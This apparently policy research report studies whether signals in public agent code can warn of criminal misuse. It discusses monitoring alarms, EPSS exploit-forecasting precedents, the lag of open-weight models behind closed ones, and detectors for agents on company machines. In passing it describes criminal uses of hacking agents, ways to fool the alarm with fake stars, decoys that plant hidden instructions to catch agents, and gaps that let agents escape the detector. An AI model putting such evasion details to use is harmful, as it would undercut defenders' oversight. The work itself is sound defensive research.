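| CyberStrikeAI | 8 November 2025 | Post to the Starlink Project, 19 December 2025 | After 26 February 2026 | At least 69 days |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Surge in stars, late January 2026 | 11 May 2026 | About 15 weeks |

Two to six months would be enough time for a government institute to test a tool and for a bank to change its procedures. But the intervals are shorter when measured to the misuse itself instead of the report. For HexStrike AI, the interval falls from 171 days to between 89 and 119 when measured to its use in December. The FortiGate attacks began 23 days after the post to the Starlink Project, and CyberStrikeAI was on the attacker's machine at most 42 days after that post.

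The signals also look better in hindsight. Developers often share security tools, and nobody would have treated one post to the Starlink Project as a warning. The servers running CyberStrikeAI are a more convincing signal, but Team Cymru first saw one on 20 January, nine days after the attacks began. It started looking into the tool only after AWS had published the attacker's address, so the signal was in the company's data but nobody was looking at it at the time. Forum posts and internet scans also aren't public code. A monitor of registries and code hosts would routinely collect only two of the four signals in the table, Villager's downloads and OpenClaw's stars.

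Three of the four agents in the table have a reported misuse, but that fraction doesn't measure what share of all such agents criminals misuse. The four are in the table because security companies wrote about them, and security companies write about tools that criminals use or seem likely to use. If developers released 400 agents for penetration testing in a year and criminals took up 4, the news would cover those 4 and perhaps one or two others that looked alarming. The news would look the same if developers had released only 8 and criminals had taken up 4. The rate of misuse would be 1 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, and a reader couldn't tell which from the reported cases.

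For the same reason, the cases can't show how often a signal isn't followed by misuse. Some of the unreported agents may have had more downloads than Villager or gained stars faster than OpenClaw, and a monitor would have flagged them too.

The lead times are also biased towards short ones. For a recently released agent, misuse that starts after two months is already in the news, but misuse that starts after three years hasn't happened yet. Criminals may still take up Villager after a long delay, or they may never have wanted it. To measure the rate of misuse or the typical lead time, a researcher would have to list every agent of one kind released in a set period, without knowing what became of them, and follow each for the same length of time.

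## Setting an alarm and testing it on past data

Testing an alarm also requires a complete list of agents, each followed for the same length of time. The researcher has to set the alarm's rules before the test so that hindsight can't influence them.

The procedure has seven steps. In the examples, a financial regulator is worried about agents that make payments, and all the figures are invented.

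1. State the event and the horizon, which is how far ahead the alarm looks. "Within 12 months, a British bank reports losing more than £1 million to fraud committed with a public payment tool for agents."
2. Choose a signal that the regulator can collect every month, such as downloads of payment tools.
3. Correct the signal for the growth of agent tools in general, for example by using payment tools' share of all downloads.
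4. Set a threshold, such as a doubling of that share within three months.
5. Replay the past. Apply the rule to saved records one month at a time, using only what the regulator could have known that month.
6. Count the hits, the missed events and the false alarms.
7. Name the action and who takes it. "Within two weeks of an alarm, the regulator asks the ten largest banks whether they see such payments."

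The regulator should decide on the action before setting the threshold, because the action determines how many false alarms are tolerable. It should also define the event the alarm is meant to predict as carefully as the signal that triggers it. For example, an alarm that predicted lasting use from a surge in stars would have been wrong about AutoGPT.

### Correcting for growth: the payment tools

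*How are AI agents used?* reports that the number of public MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase in 13 months, which sounds like a reason for alarm. But the number of public tools of all kinds rose from about 4,900 to 177,000 over the same period, or 36-fold. Dividing one by the other gives the corrected growth:

34 ÷ 36 = 0.94

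A result well above 1 would mean payment tools were spreading faster than the rest. A result of about 1 means they kept pace, so the count alone shows no shift towards payments.

The comparison is rough because the first figure counts servers and the second counts tools. In February 2026 the average server had about 9 tools. If that was also true in January 2025, there were about 530 servers then, and the share with payment tools fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.1 percent. If early servers averaged only 5 tools, there were about 980 of them, and the payment share rose from 4.8 to 8.1 percent. The choice of unit could therefore decide whether the alarm goes off. Stein has the creation date of each server, so counting servers for both figures would show whether the share rose or fell.

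It is also unclear how many of the 1,578 servers can move money. Stein had a language model place each server on a five-point scale: no payment functions, information only, payment requests, payments through a company such as Stripe, and direct payments such as cryptocurrency transfers. The paper's text describes the 1,578 as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption describes them as having "any tools for payments", which could include servers that only display invoices. People agreed with the model's labels 83 percent of the time (kappa 0.42).

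A change in the mix of payment servers might be a better signal than the size of the group. Stein reports a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency. Regulators worry about these payments because they are harder to reverse and less closely supervised. If the share of payment servers that allow them rose from a tenth to half, a regulator would want to know, even if payment servers as a whole only kept pace with other tools.

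The correction doesn't show that payment tools are safe, either. A regulator concerned about how much money agents could move in total should still look at the uncorrected count, which is 34 times as high as it was.

### The trial with the Bank of England

The payment monitoring was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Stein presents it as a way to scan for early trends. If payment tools seem to be spreading, the authorities can interview particular companies or ask for data on how people use agents. If the alarm turns out to be false, they lose little more than the time spent in a few meetings.

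According to Stein, surveys of regulated companies can show exactly who uses an agent and for what, but they may come months or a year later. Public tools appear early, but their download counts give little information about who is behind them.

The trial shows that a government can collect and use such a signal, but not how well the signal predicts anything. Stein sets no threshold and leaves that to future work, so there are no hits or false alarms to count.

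*How are AI agents used?* cites a calendar tool as evidence that public tools appear early. Someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own Google Calendar tool to its chatbot about four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same about eight months later, in August. Similarly, a wallet tool for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase was released on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April.

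These lead times are real, but Stein picked the examples after the official tools had appeared. Nobody has counted the unofficial servers that no company followed with an official tool. Connecting a calendar to an agent is also such an obvious idea that Anthropic and OpenAI might already have been planning their tools.

The idea would be easy to test, though, because companies' product announcements are dated. A researcher could list every service that had an unofficial server by the end of 2024, then check which of them had an official tool in a major chatbot a year later. If 10 of 100 did, an unofficial server would have correctly predicted an official tool 10 percent of the time. This wouldn't measure how well public code predicts misuse, but it would let researchers practise the procedure on an event that happens often.

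### Why growth forecasts disagree

Another way to set a threshold is to forecast a signal and raise the alarm when the real number goes well above the forecast. Monthly downloads of MCP servers grew from 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, which is 175-fold. If growth was exponential, meaning that downloads always took the same time to double, then:

doubling time = 13 months ÷ log₂(175) = 13 ÷ 7.45 = 1.7 months

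Nothing doubles every 1.7 months for long. An S-shaped curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential one, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. A common version is the logistic curve, where L is the ceiling, k the speed of growth and m the month in which growth is halfway to the ceiling:

downloads in month t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The table compares an exponential curve with two S-shaped ones, whose ceilings are invented. All three pass through the same two real data points, from January 2025 and February 2026.

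| Monthly downloads (millions) | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| July 2025 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| March 2026 | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| August 2026 | 152 | 65 | 20 |
| February 2027 | 1,647 | 96 | 20 |

In July 2025, the first two curves are about 6 percent apart, a difference that a single busy build server could hide. A year after the last data point, they differ by a factor of 17. The exponential forecast for February 2027 is about seven times LangChain's monthly downloads in April 2026, which is hard to believe for MCP servers alone.

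More monthly data would help rule out the lowest ceiling, but the ceiling is the hardest thing to estimate while growth is still fast. Stein fitted a curve that levels off to general-purpose tools' share of downloads and got a ceiling of 55 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 50 to 100 percent, so the share might already have stopped growing or might keep growing until it included every download.

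Past projects suggest that growth usually slows. Zhang and colleagues found that star counts for most of the 15 agent frameworks they studied followed an S-shaped curve, and by the 24th month most were growing at less than half their initial rate. Langflow was an exception. It ranked tenth after six months, then grew from 48,680 to 146,224 stars in its third year, although many of those stars are suspect.

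An alarm based on a long forecast would depend mostly on which curve the researcher chose. If downloads reached 60 million in August 2026, they would be far below the exponential forecast but three times the lowest forecast. The forecasts are much closer together one month ahead. A monitor should therefore forecast only a month or two ahead and update the forecast whenever new data arrive.

### When nearly all the warnings are false

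The rarity of misuse is a harder problem than the choice of curve. Suppose that developers publish 10,000 new agent repositories a month and that criminals later misuse 5 of them. An alarm detects 80 percent of the misused ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

- true warnings: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100
- precision: 4 ÷ 104 = 3.8 percent

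Most of the warnings are false, as with the detectors of impostor packages, but the alarm might still help someone choose which repositories to read. At an hour per repository, checking 104 warnings would take one person about three weeks each month. If the reader recognises 90 percent of the dangerous agents and wrongly passes on 5 percent of the harmless ones, 3.6 true warnings and 5 false ones remain, so about 42 percent of the warnings that reach a bank or a code host would be true. The second check helps so much because the reader looks at what the code does, which the alarm didn't use.

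Rare events also make the alarm hard to test. If it caught 4 of 5 misused agents in its first month, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 28 to over 99 percent. If it caught 48 of 60 in its first year, the interval would still run from about 68 to 89 percent.

### The nearest tested precedent: forecasting which flaws attackers will exploit

Researchers have tested alarms at scale in computer security. Companies have more flaws in their software than they have time to fix, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores. The model's inputs include the type of flaw, the company whose product has it, and whether exploit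 code is public on GitHub or elsewhere.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of the system, which made forecasts twelve months ahead. Users found this impractical because they were deciding what to fix in the next round of updates, so the second version switched to 30 days. The shorter horizon also lets the developers check a forecast after a month.

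Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested the third version of EPSS in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, had it score every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days. The attack data came from networks of sensors that had recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 different flaws since July 2016. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, EPSS had a precision of 78.5 percent and a recall of 67.8 percent. The best rule based only on a standard severity score had a precision of 6.5 percent and a recall of 32.3 percent.

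These impressive results probably overstate how well EPSS works as an early warning. Attackers must have been exploiting many of the flaws for months or years before the test, and continued exploitation is easier to predict than a first attack.

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a test closer to early warning. They took flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 and looked at each one exactly 30 days after publication. They excluded flaws already on a US government list of those known to be exploited, flagged the 5 percent with the highest EPSS scores, and checked which flaws joined the list in the next 180 days. EPSS caught 16 of the 40 that joined, and the severity score caught 5. But EPSS flagged 1,919 flaws in all, so its precision was 0.83 percent. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and the severity score caught 4.

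Precision fell from 78.5 to 0.83 percent mostly because the event being predicted was much rarer in the 2025 test. Sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022 alone, whereas only 40 of the 38,368 flaws in the 2025 test joined the government list. EPSS still did about eight times better than picking flaws at random. An alarm for agents would have to predict an event at least as rare as a flaw joining that list.

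The study also shows why a replay must use the scores available at the time. One flaw had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days, and it joined the government list about seven weeks later. A researcher who used the second score to test a decision from the first week would overstate how well the alarm worked. Using a score from after the listing would be even worse, because the 2023 model uses the government list as an input. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided both errors by using archived daily scores. Stein's payment count would not meet the same requirement, because the model labelled the servers from January 2025 using their descriptions from that October.

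Flagging a fixed share of items is a practical way to set a threshold, because reviewers can choose a number they have time to check. It works badly when many items have the same score. In the 2025 test, flaws tied at 9.8 out of 10 took 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the severity list, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of the list. Ranking new projects by stars would have the same problem, because a great many have none or one.

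### An alarm based on GitHub stars

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, tested a signal much like the ones a monitor of agents would use. For each security flaw, they counted the GitHub users who had created, starred or forked a repository with code for exploiting it. They chose the threshold that worked best for one year and applied it unchanged to the next. The best threshold varied between 11 and 27 users, but the previous year's threshold was nearly as accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.51, never more than 0.014 below the best possible.

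With a threshold of 12 users, the alarm flags 2,012 flaws, of which 873 are known to be exploited, a precision of 43 percent. Those 873 are 62 percent of the exploited flaws that have a repository that could set off the alarm, but only 19 percent of all 4,610 exploited flaws in the study. Most of the others have no such repository.

Akhoundali and colleagues argue that the signal predicts exploitation rather than reacting to the news. On average, a flaw attracted 176 interactions in its busiest 30 days before it joined the government list and 14 in its busiest 30 days afterwards. However, a flaw joins the list only after somebody has exploited it. Interest that peaks before the listing may still come after the first attack, so this result doesn't show that the signal precedes exploitation.

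The content of the code seems to be a better signal than its existence or popularity. In *Technical Report – Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) predicted which of 103,137 flaws would get a working exploit, as opposed to a demonstration that may only crash the program. The existence of public demonstration code was a weak signal, but features of the code, such as its complexity, were much more informative. A month after disclosure, their model could find 60 percent of the flaws that got a working exploit, with a precision of 86 percent, compared with 49 percent for the best earlier method.

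Their replay covered flaws disclosed from 2010 to March 2020. The researchers retrained the model every six months on what was known at the time. They left out the most recent year of flaws because some would get an exploit later, and labelling those harmless would have taught the model the wrong pattern. Anyone training an alarm on recent agents would have to leave out the newest ones for the same reason.

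Alarms also become less accurate with age. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the third version of EPSS slowly lost accuracy over two years. The company, which develops EPSS, released a fifth version in June 2026 that uses a modified form of Akhoundali and colleagues' GitHub count. Its announcement, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, reports that the new version scored 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version and about 0.025 for random guessing. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the GitHub count from the effects of the other changes.

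### What agents lack

Researchers can score these forecasts because software flaws are well documented. Each flaw has a public identifier and a publication date, and attackers try to exploit thousands of them every month. An attempt to exploit a known flaw often has a recognisable pattern, so sensors can record it and its date even if the victim never notices.

Agents have no comparable records and no identifier that stays the same when someone renames or forks the project. An attack made with an agent can look just like one made with ordinary tools, so sensor data often doesn't show which program was used. An agent with no reported misuse may be harmless, or its victims may not know which program was used against them.

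There are also very few known cases of misuse, with reports for only three of the four agents in the previous section. Even if an alarm had caught all three, its true detection rate could be as low as 29 percent, the lower bound of a 95 percent confidence interval.

For the same reason, we can't assume that forecasts about agents would be as accurate as forecasts about exploits. About 31 percent of the flaws that Suciu and colleagues studied had a known working exploit. With a precision of 86 percent and a recall of 60 percent, their model must have wrongly flagged about 4.4 percent of the flaws without one. At the same error rates, the 10,000 invented repositories would produce 3 true warnings and about 440 false ones, a precision of less than 1 percent.

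To get around this, a researcher could start with an event that has more cases and dated records, such as the appearance of impostor packages, and test whether a surge in an agent's downloads predicts an impostor package within 30 days. If it does, that would show that the signals carry some information about criminals' interest, but not that they predict crimes committed with the agent itself.

### The case for an alarm and the case against

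The best argument for an alarm is that it takes little effort and that ignoring the signals is also risky. A program can collect the signals automatically, and a false alarm that only leads someone to read some code wastes an hour. The work on software flaws shows that public code contains information about attackers. Published exploit code contributed more than any other type of input to the 2023 version of EPSS.

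Public interest can reveal a danger that is missing from official records. Akhoundali and colleagues noticed that one flaw was popular on GitHub although the official catalogue had rejected it as invalid. A few days later, leaked chats showed that a ransomware group had discussed the flaw, and the catalogue reinstated it in March 2025. This is only one case, but anyone who followed up the signal would have been investigating the flaw before it was reinstated.

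It also makes sense to start before anyone knows whether the alarm works, because a researcher in 2028 can test it only if somebody saved the signals and warnings in 2026.

The strongest argument against an alarm is that people would act on it before anyone could show that it works. With so few known cases, a regulator might go years without learning whether the alarm's warnings were better than chance. Developers of harmless security tools would face suspicion in the meantime.

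Criminals could also manipulate the alarm. At €0.08 per fake star, faking the 12 users needed to reach Akhoundali and colleagues' threshold would cost about €1, so someone with €100 could set off about 100 false alarms and keep the reviewers busy. To hide a tool, a criminal could release it under several names so that no single copy reached the threshold. Jacobs and colleagues considered similar attacks on EPSS and knew of none in practice. They expect EPSS's many separate data sources to limit the damage, and an alarm for agents would also need many separate sources.

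Keeping the rules secret makes them harder to game, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the data, model or code behind EPSS. Writing for CERT/CC, a US software security centre, a member of the group that advises on EPSS calls the process opaque and warns that it could end if a couple of key people stopped donating their work.

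Another objection is privacy, because the most useful signals involve the names of people who star, fork or contribute to a project. Most people who star a hacking tool are probably students or defenders, so a government that kept these names would have a file on many innocent people. A monitor can reduce the problem by storing only totals, but then it can't check whether the same accounts are behind several surges. Akhoundali and colleagues report that GitHub has recently stopped showing which users starred a repository, which protects those users but makes fake stars harder for outsiders to detect.

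Finally, a public warning advertises the tool. Suciu and colleagues cite a flaw in Windows that attackers began to exploit within two days after demonstration code was released. A public ranking of the most dangerous new agents would help attackers choose among them, especially criminals who lack the skill to judge the tools themselves.

The monitor could instead send each warning privately to the people who can act on it, and deposit a dated, sealed copy with an independent body. After the horizon had passed, that body would publish the warning and what had happened. Criminals would learn little from a year-old warning, and outsiders could count the hits and false alarms. Some old warnings would have to stay sealed, because a tool that nobody has misused after a year may still be dangerous.

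## What public code cannot show, and what can fill the gaps

Stars, downloads and code reveal little about how capable an agent is or what people use it for, and they don't cover unpublished agents. An alarm based on these records has the same limits. Other sources can fill some of the gaps, but each is also incomplete.

### Popularity and capability

Huang and colleagues, who counted the downloads and dependents of 51 Python agent frameworks, also tested how well agents built with them perform. They had two AI coding agents, one using GPT-5.4 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, write an agent with each framework for each of four benchmarks. They used 50 tasks from each benchmark, covering fixing bugs, dealing with customers, combining MCP tools and working from a command line. All the finished agents ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4 Nano.

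The median combination of framework and benchmark solved 32 percent of its tasks, and the best solved 80 percent. Popularity was a poor guide to these results. For 30 frameworks, the tables give both monthly downloads and a bug-fixing score for the agent that Opus wrote, and the rank correlation between the two is only 0.16. LangChain, with 233.1 million downloads a month, scored 30 percent, while GPTSwarm, with 28 downloads a month, scored 54 percent.

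Two programs that depend on the same framework can differ greatly in capability, and a count of dependents doesn't show the difference. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents written by Opus solved 41 percent of their tasks on average, compared with 22 percent for those written by GPT-5.4, which often wrote a minimal program that called the model once and stopped. With the framework AG2, GPT-5.4's agent fixed none of the bugs and Opus's fixed 48 percent. Every agent ran on the same model, so the experiment can't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the model that writes an agent matters more than the model that runs it.

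Finished harnesses also vary. With GPT-5.4 Nano inside, Claude Code solved 48 percent of the bug-fixing tasks and the open-source OpenCode solved 76 percent. (With 50 tasks, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance, but 28 points probably isn't.)

The model an agent runs on very probably matters a great deal too. Mini-SWE-agent matches much larger harnesses with only about 100 lines of code, so most of its ability must come from the model. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that users can often switch to another provider's model, or to one on their own machine, by changing a single setting. An agent can therefore become more dangerous months after publication without any new commits to its repository.

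One such change came with Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026. In a test by the US standards agency NIST (2026), it completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts. The two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it, so the test was very different from a real break-in at a well-run company. Still, anyone with a suitable harness could now try the same attack with a model that no provider can switch off.

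The best way to fill this gap is to test the code. The most expensive of the generated agents cost about $0.40 a task, or $20 for 50 tasks. Huang and colleagues estimate that a much stronger model would cost about 40 times as much, or about $800 for the same 50 tasks. A monitor could therefore retest a short list of worrying agents whenever a major open-weight model comes out. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the key releases between February and August 2026, so this would mean a few rounds of tests a year. The tasks would have to resemble the harm the monitor is worried about, since a bug-fixing score is weak evidence of an agent's ability to commit fraud.

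### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By this measure, the gap between the best open-weight model and closed models grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

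Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects the group's research on the subject, lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be wider in hacking. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

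Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public data but 8 to 10 months on those with private data, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka points out that companies may reach a score with an unreleased model before they release one, so the time since a company first had the capability may be even longer.

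The lag between closed and open-weight models gives monitors useful warning. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, an open-weight model will probably have it within three to ten months, and defenders can start preparing at once. That is at least as much notice as the signals in the dated cases gave, and it doesn't depend on finding the right repository. However, the lag doesn't show which agent criminals will use or whom they will attack.

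Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. Many people would have to rent servers to run the largest open-weight models, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer caught up with the best closed ones within a year.

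Nobody can recall a model after its release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual criminals, but people who already have copies can keep using them.

### What model downloads add

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, counts how often people download each one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the site hosts more than 200,000 models for generating text. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. People take up new models quickly, so a monitor can use download counts to choose which models to use when it retests an agent.

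Model downloads have the same problems as package downloads, and they also miss use through hosting companies, which can download a large model once and then serve it to thousands of customers. Download counts therefore probably understate use of the most capable models, which few people can run at home.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) avoids these problems by counting the models that scientists use in their papers. Among papers that use only one family of models, the share using GPT fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026, while Alibaba's mostly open-weight Qwen rose to 22 percent. Meta's Llama peaked at 12 percent in 2025 and fell to 8.6 percent. These figures are good evidence of which models scientists choose, but criminals may choose different ones.

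People also adapt open-weight models and upload the results. These derivatives can show a purpose that the original model's download count can't. For example, deepfake add-ons showed one use of the image model Flux. But many derivatives are only compressed copies that run on smaller machines, and someone who adapts a model for fraud has no reason to upload the result. Neither downloads nor derivatives show which models people put into agents.

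### Browsers, shells and tools that agents write themselves

In the download data from *How are AI agents used?*, general-purpose tools, such as a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands), made up half of downloads by February 2026. The data show that someone installed a browser tool, but not whether the agent uses it to book flights or to open fraudulent accounts.

The records probably overstate how much of agents' work is software work. Stein compares the download figures with usage data from three services: OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models; the Claude API, which lets developers build on Anthropic's models; and Comet, a browser with a built-in agent.

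| Source | What it counts | Computer and mathematical work | Office and administrative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | Downloads | 92.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens (pieces of text) | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude API | Use | 51.7% | 15.1% |
| Comet | Queries | 30.4% | 5.0% |

The rows count different things for different customers, and some of the requests come from ordinary programs instead of agents. Still, the share of office work is almost 14 times as high on the Claude API as in the downloads. A gap that large suggests that agents do a good deal of office work that registries don't record.

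Agents can also write a tool when they need one and never publish it. According to Stein, easier tool-making could lead developers to publish more tools or reduce their need for public ones. Stein warns that the paper's method "will cease to be useful" if agents build their own tools as they need them.

Coding agents can already write new agents at low cost. Huang and colleagues gave their coding agents five minutes to write each new agent, and 57 percent of the attempts produced one that ran. The average attempt cost between $0.60 and $3.40, depending on the framework. When the coding agents had no documentation or source code to read, a third of their attempts still produced an agent that used the framework properly. Many of these agents failed at most of their tasks, but a criminal can try again for another dollar or two.

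Public code can't show how many private agent tools exist. If developers were shifting to private tools, one sign would be a slowdown in new public tools while model providers' data showed agents doing more. Anyone who tracked only new public tools would wrongly conclude that agents had stopped spreading.

### Agents that never reach a public repository

Many agents and tools are private for ordinary reasons. For example, a company may connect an agent to its own customer database with code that nobody outside the company needs. Public server lists such as Cohere's omit these private tools, and download counts miss most hosted services, such as the ready-made calendar connectors in chatbots.

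A survey that Stein cites suggests what is missing from the download data. Of 69 respondents, 48 percent reported using agents for technology and 44 percent for finance and banking. In the download data, servers for business, finance and customer service together account for only 5 percent. The survey and download percentages aren't directly comparable, because respondents could name several fields, but finance was nearly as common as technology in the survey and hardly appears in the downloads.

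Companies don't always know what their own staff are running. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that looked at nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor also reports that security teams see about a third of the AI their organisation uses. It has a commercial interest in making this gap look large, so both figures, especially the second, need independent confirmation.

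Chinese use is another large gap. China has 21 percent of the world's workers but accounts for only 11 percent of the PyPI downloads of MCP servers in Stein's data. For servers that can act, its share is about 5 percent. Lower use in China may explain some of the difference, but PyPI's users are mainly Western, and its count excludes downloads from private mirrors. Most research on agents also relies on GitHub, so it could miss projects that are only on Chinese code hosts such as Gitee.

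The gap in coverage of Chinese marketplaces and code hosts matters more now that Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and CyberStrikeAI came from a Chinese developer. This gap is probably the easiest to reduce, since a researcher who reads Chinese could search those sites with the same methods.

Finally, some people switch off their agents' traces or keep their tools to themselves, as the FortiGate attacker did with ARXON. This always makes counts too low, but a monitor can't correct for it by adding the same percentage to every count, because criminals probably hide their use more often than others do.

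### Scanning the internet and setting up decoys

Internet scans can find agents that are running, whether or not their code is public. Scans found the servers running CyberStrikeAI and the exposed copies of OpenClaw, although two companies' counts of the OpenClaw copies differed more than sixfold.

A scan can find only programs that respond when an unknown computer contacts them. An agent behind an ordinary home router or company firewall usually doesn't respond. A typical local MCP server doesn't either, because the agent starts it and communicates with it on the same machine. Scans therefore mostly count services that are meant to be public and programs that users carelessly left exposed.

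A decoy is a computer that looks easy to break into and has no real users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is either an attacker or a researcher. It records when each attempt began, which is the kind of date an alarm's designers need.

The difficult part is telling an agent from an ordinary attack program or a person. One approach is to hide a written instruction in the decoy, such as a request to open a particular harmless page. A language model might follow the instruction, but an ordinary scanner would ignore it. If the visitor opens the page within seconds, a model is probably reading the text. This test misses agents that ignore such instructions, and it can't identify the harness around a model it detects.

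Decoys work best against attacks on large numbers of machines, like the one on the FortiGate firewalls. An attacker targeting one bank will never touch them. Decoys would also have to match the type of crime being studied. To study the invented tool for sending bulk text messages, a researcher would need decoy phone numbers, not servers.

### Detecting agents on company machines

A company can search its own computers for agents, including agents whose code was never public. Canale and Soulis built a program called Agent Detector to do this and tested it on Windows in November 2026.

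Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent, because other programs, such as the one that installs npm packages, also keep a connection to a remote service and run commands. Agent Detector therefore checks whether a program is connected to a known model service, using a list of 184 entries, and whether it runs commands. It combines this with other evidence, such as installed software and configuration files.

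The test used 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs. Three of the harmless programs were copies of the agents, except that they contacted ordinary services instead of models. Canale and Soulis repeated the test five times on one workstation and counted the majority result.

| Method | Agents detected | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
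| Scripting program with a web connection that runs commands | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Any program with a web connection that runs commands | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

The first method could not detect the artificial agents because they weren't known products. The perfect score in the last row is less certain than it looks. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent and the true false-alarm rate as high as 34 percent (the limits of the 95 percent confidence intervals). Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector after seeing some of its mistakes on the same test, and the detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs.

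The test also favoured the detector because each scan ran within seconds of the agent starting. Many model providers share internet addresses with unrelated services, so the detector identifies them using a temporary Windows record of the domain names the computer has looked up. The entry it needs expires within about five minutes. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opens such a connection and keeps it open.

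Agents that connect only intermittently are also hard to detect. One that contacted Anthropic's service every ten seconds appeared in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans (38 percent). Assuming each scan had an independent 38 percent chance of finding such an agent, hourly scans would have a 98 percent chance of detecting it at least once if it ran for eight hours, but only a 38 percent chance if it ran for one hour.

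Agent Detector missed three other kinds of agent altogether: one that reached its model through an unknown relay written into its code, one that ran for five seconds between scans, and one that ran inside a Linux system on the Windows machine.

A better detector would help a public monitor only if companies shared their results. An institute could ask a few hundred companies to run the same detector and report monthly totals, which would show how quickly agents spread at work. The institute would learn little about criminals, because they won't install a detector on their own machines.

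### Usage data and misuse reports from model providers

Model providers have the most direct evidence of what agents do, because they receive the requests. They can count tool calls instead of installations, and they can often see what task an agent is using a browser or shell for. On OpenRouter, for example, tool calling accounted for about 15 percent of all tokens by late 2025, according to research that Stein cites.

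Each provider sees only its own customers, though, and decides what to publish about them. ChatGPT and Claude aren't available in China, so their data can't fill that gap. Companies that host open-weight models could supply some of the missing data, but no company receives the requests when someone runs a model at home. A monitor would also want providers to sort their data into the same categories, which they currently don't.

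Providers also publish misuse reports after they catch someone abusing their models or their security teams investigate an attack. These reports can name the public tools involved, as Google's did in May 2026 for HexStrike AI and OpenClaw, so they are the best available source of confirmed events for testing an alarm. They would be more useful if they always gave the date the misuse began and the version of the tool.

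Like the dated cases, these reports can't give a rate of misuse, and even their trend is hard to interpret. A rise in reported cases may mean that a provider has hired more investigators. If reports fell in the months after a strong open-weight model came out, attackers might have stopped, or they might have moved to a model that no provider can monitor.

### Which source to use for which question

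| Question | Best source | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| What can an agent do? | Tests of its code with current models, repeated after major releases | Test tasks may not resemble the feared harm |
| When will anyone be able to run a model with a given ability? | The gap between open-weight and closed models | Companies' unreleased models; public benchmarks may understate the gap |
| What do people do with browser and shell tools? | Usage data from model providers | Models on people's own machines |
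| How many agents do companies run? | Detectors on company machines, with shared totals | Short-lived agents and companies that don't take part |
| How many agents and servers are open to the internet? | Repeated scans with one method | Anything behind a router or firewall |
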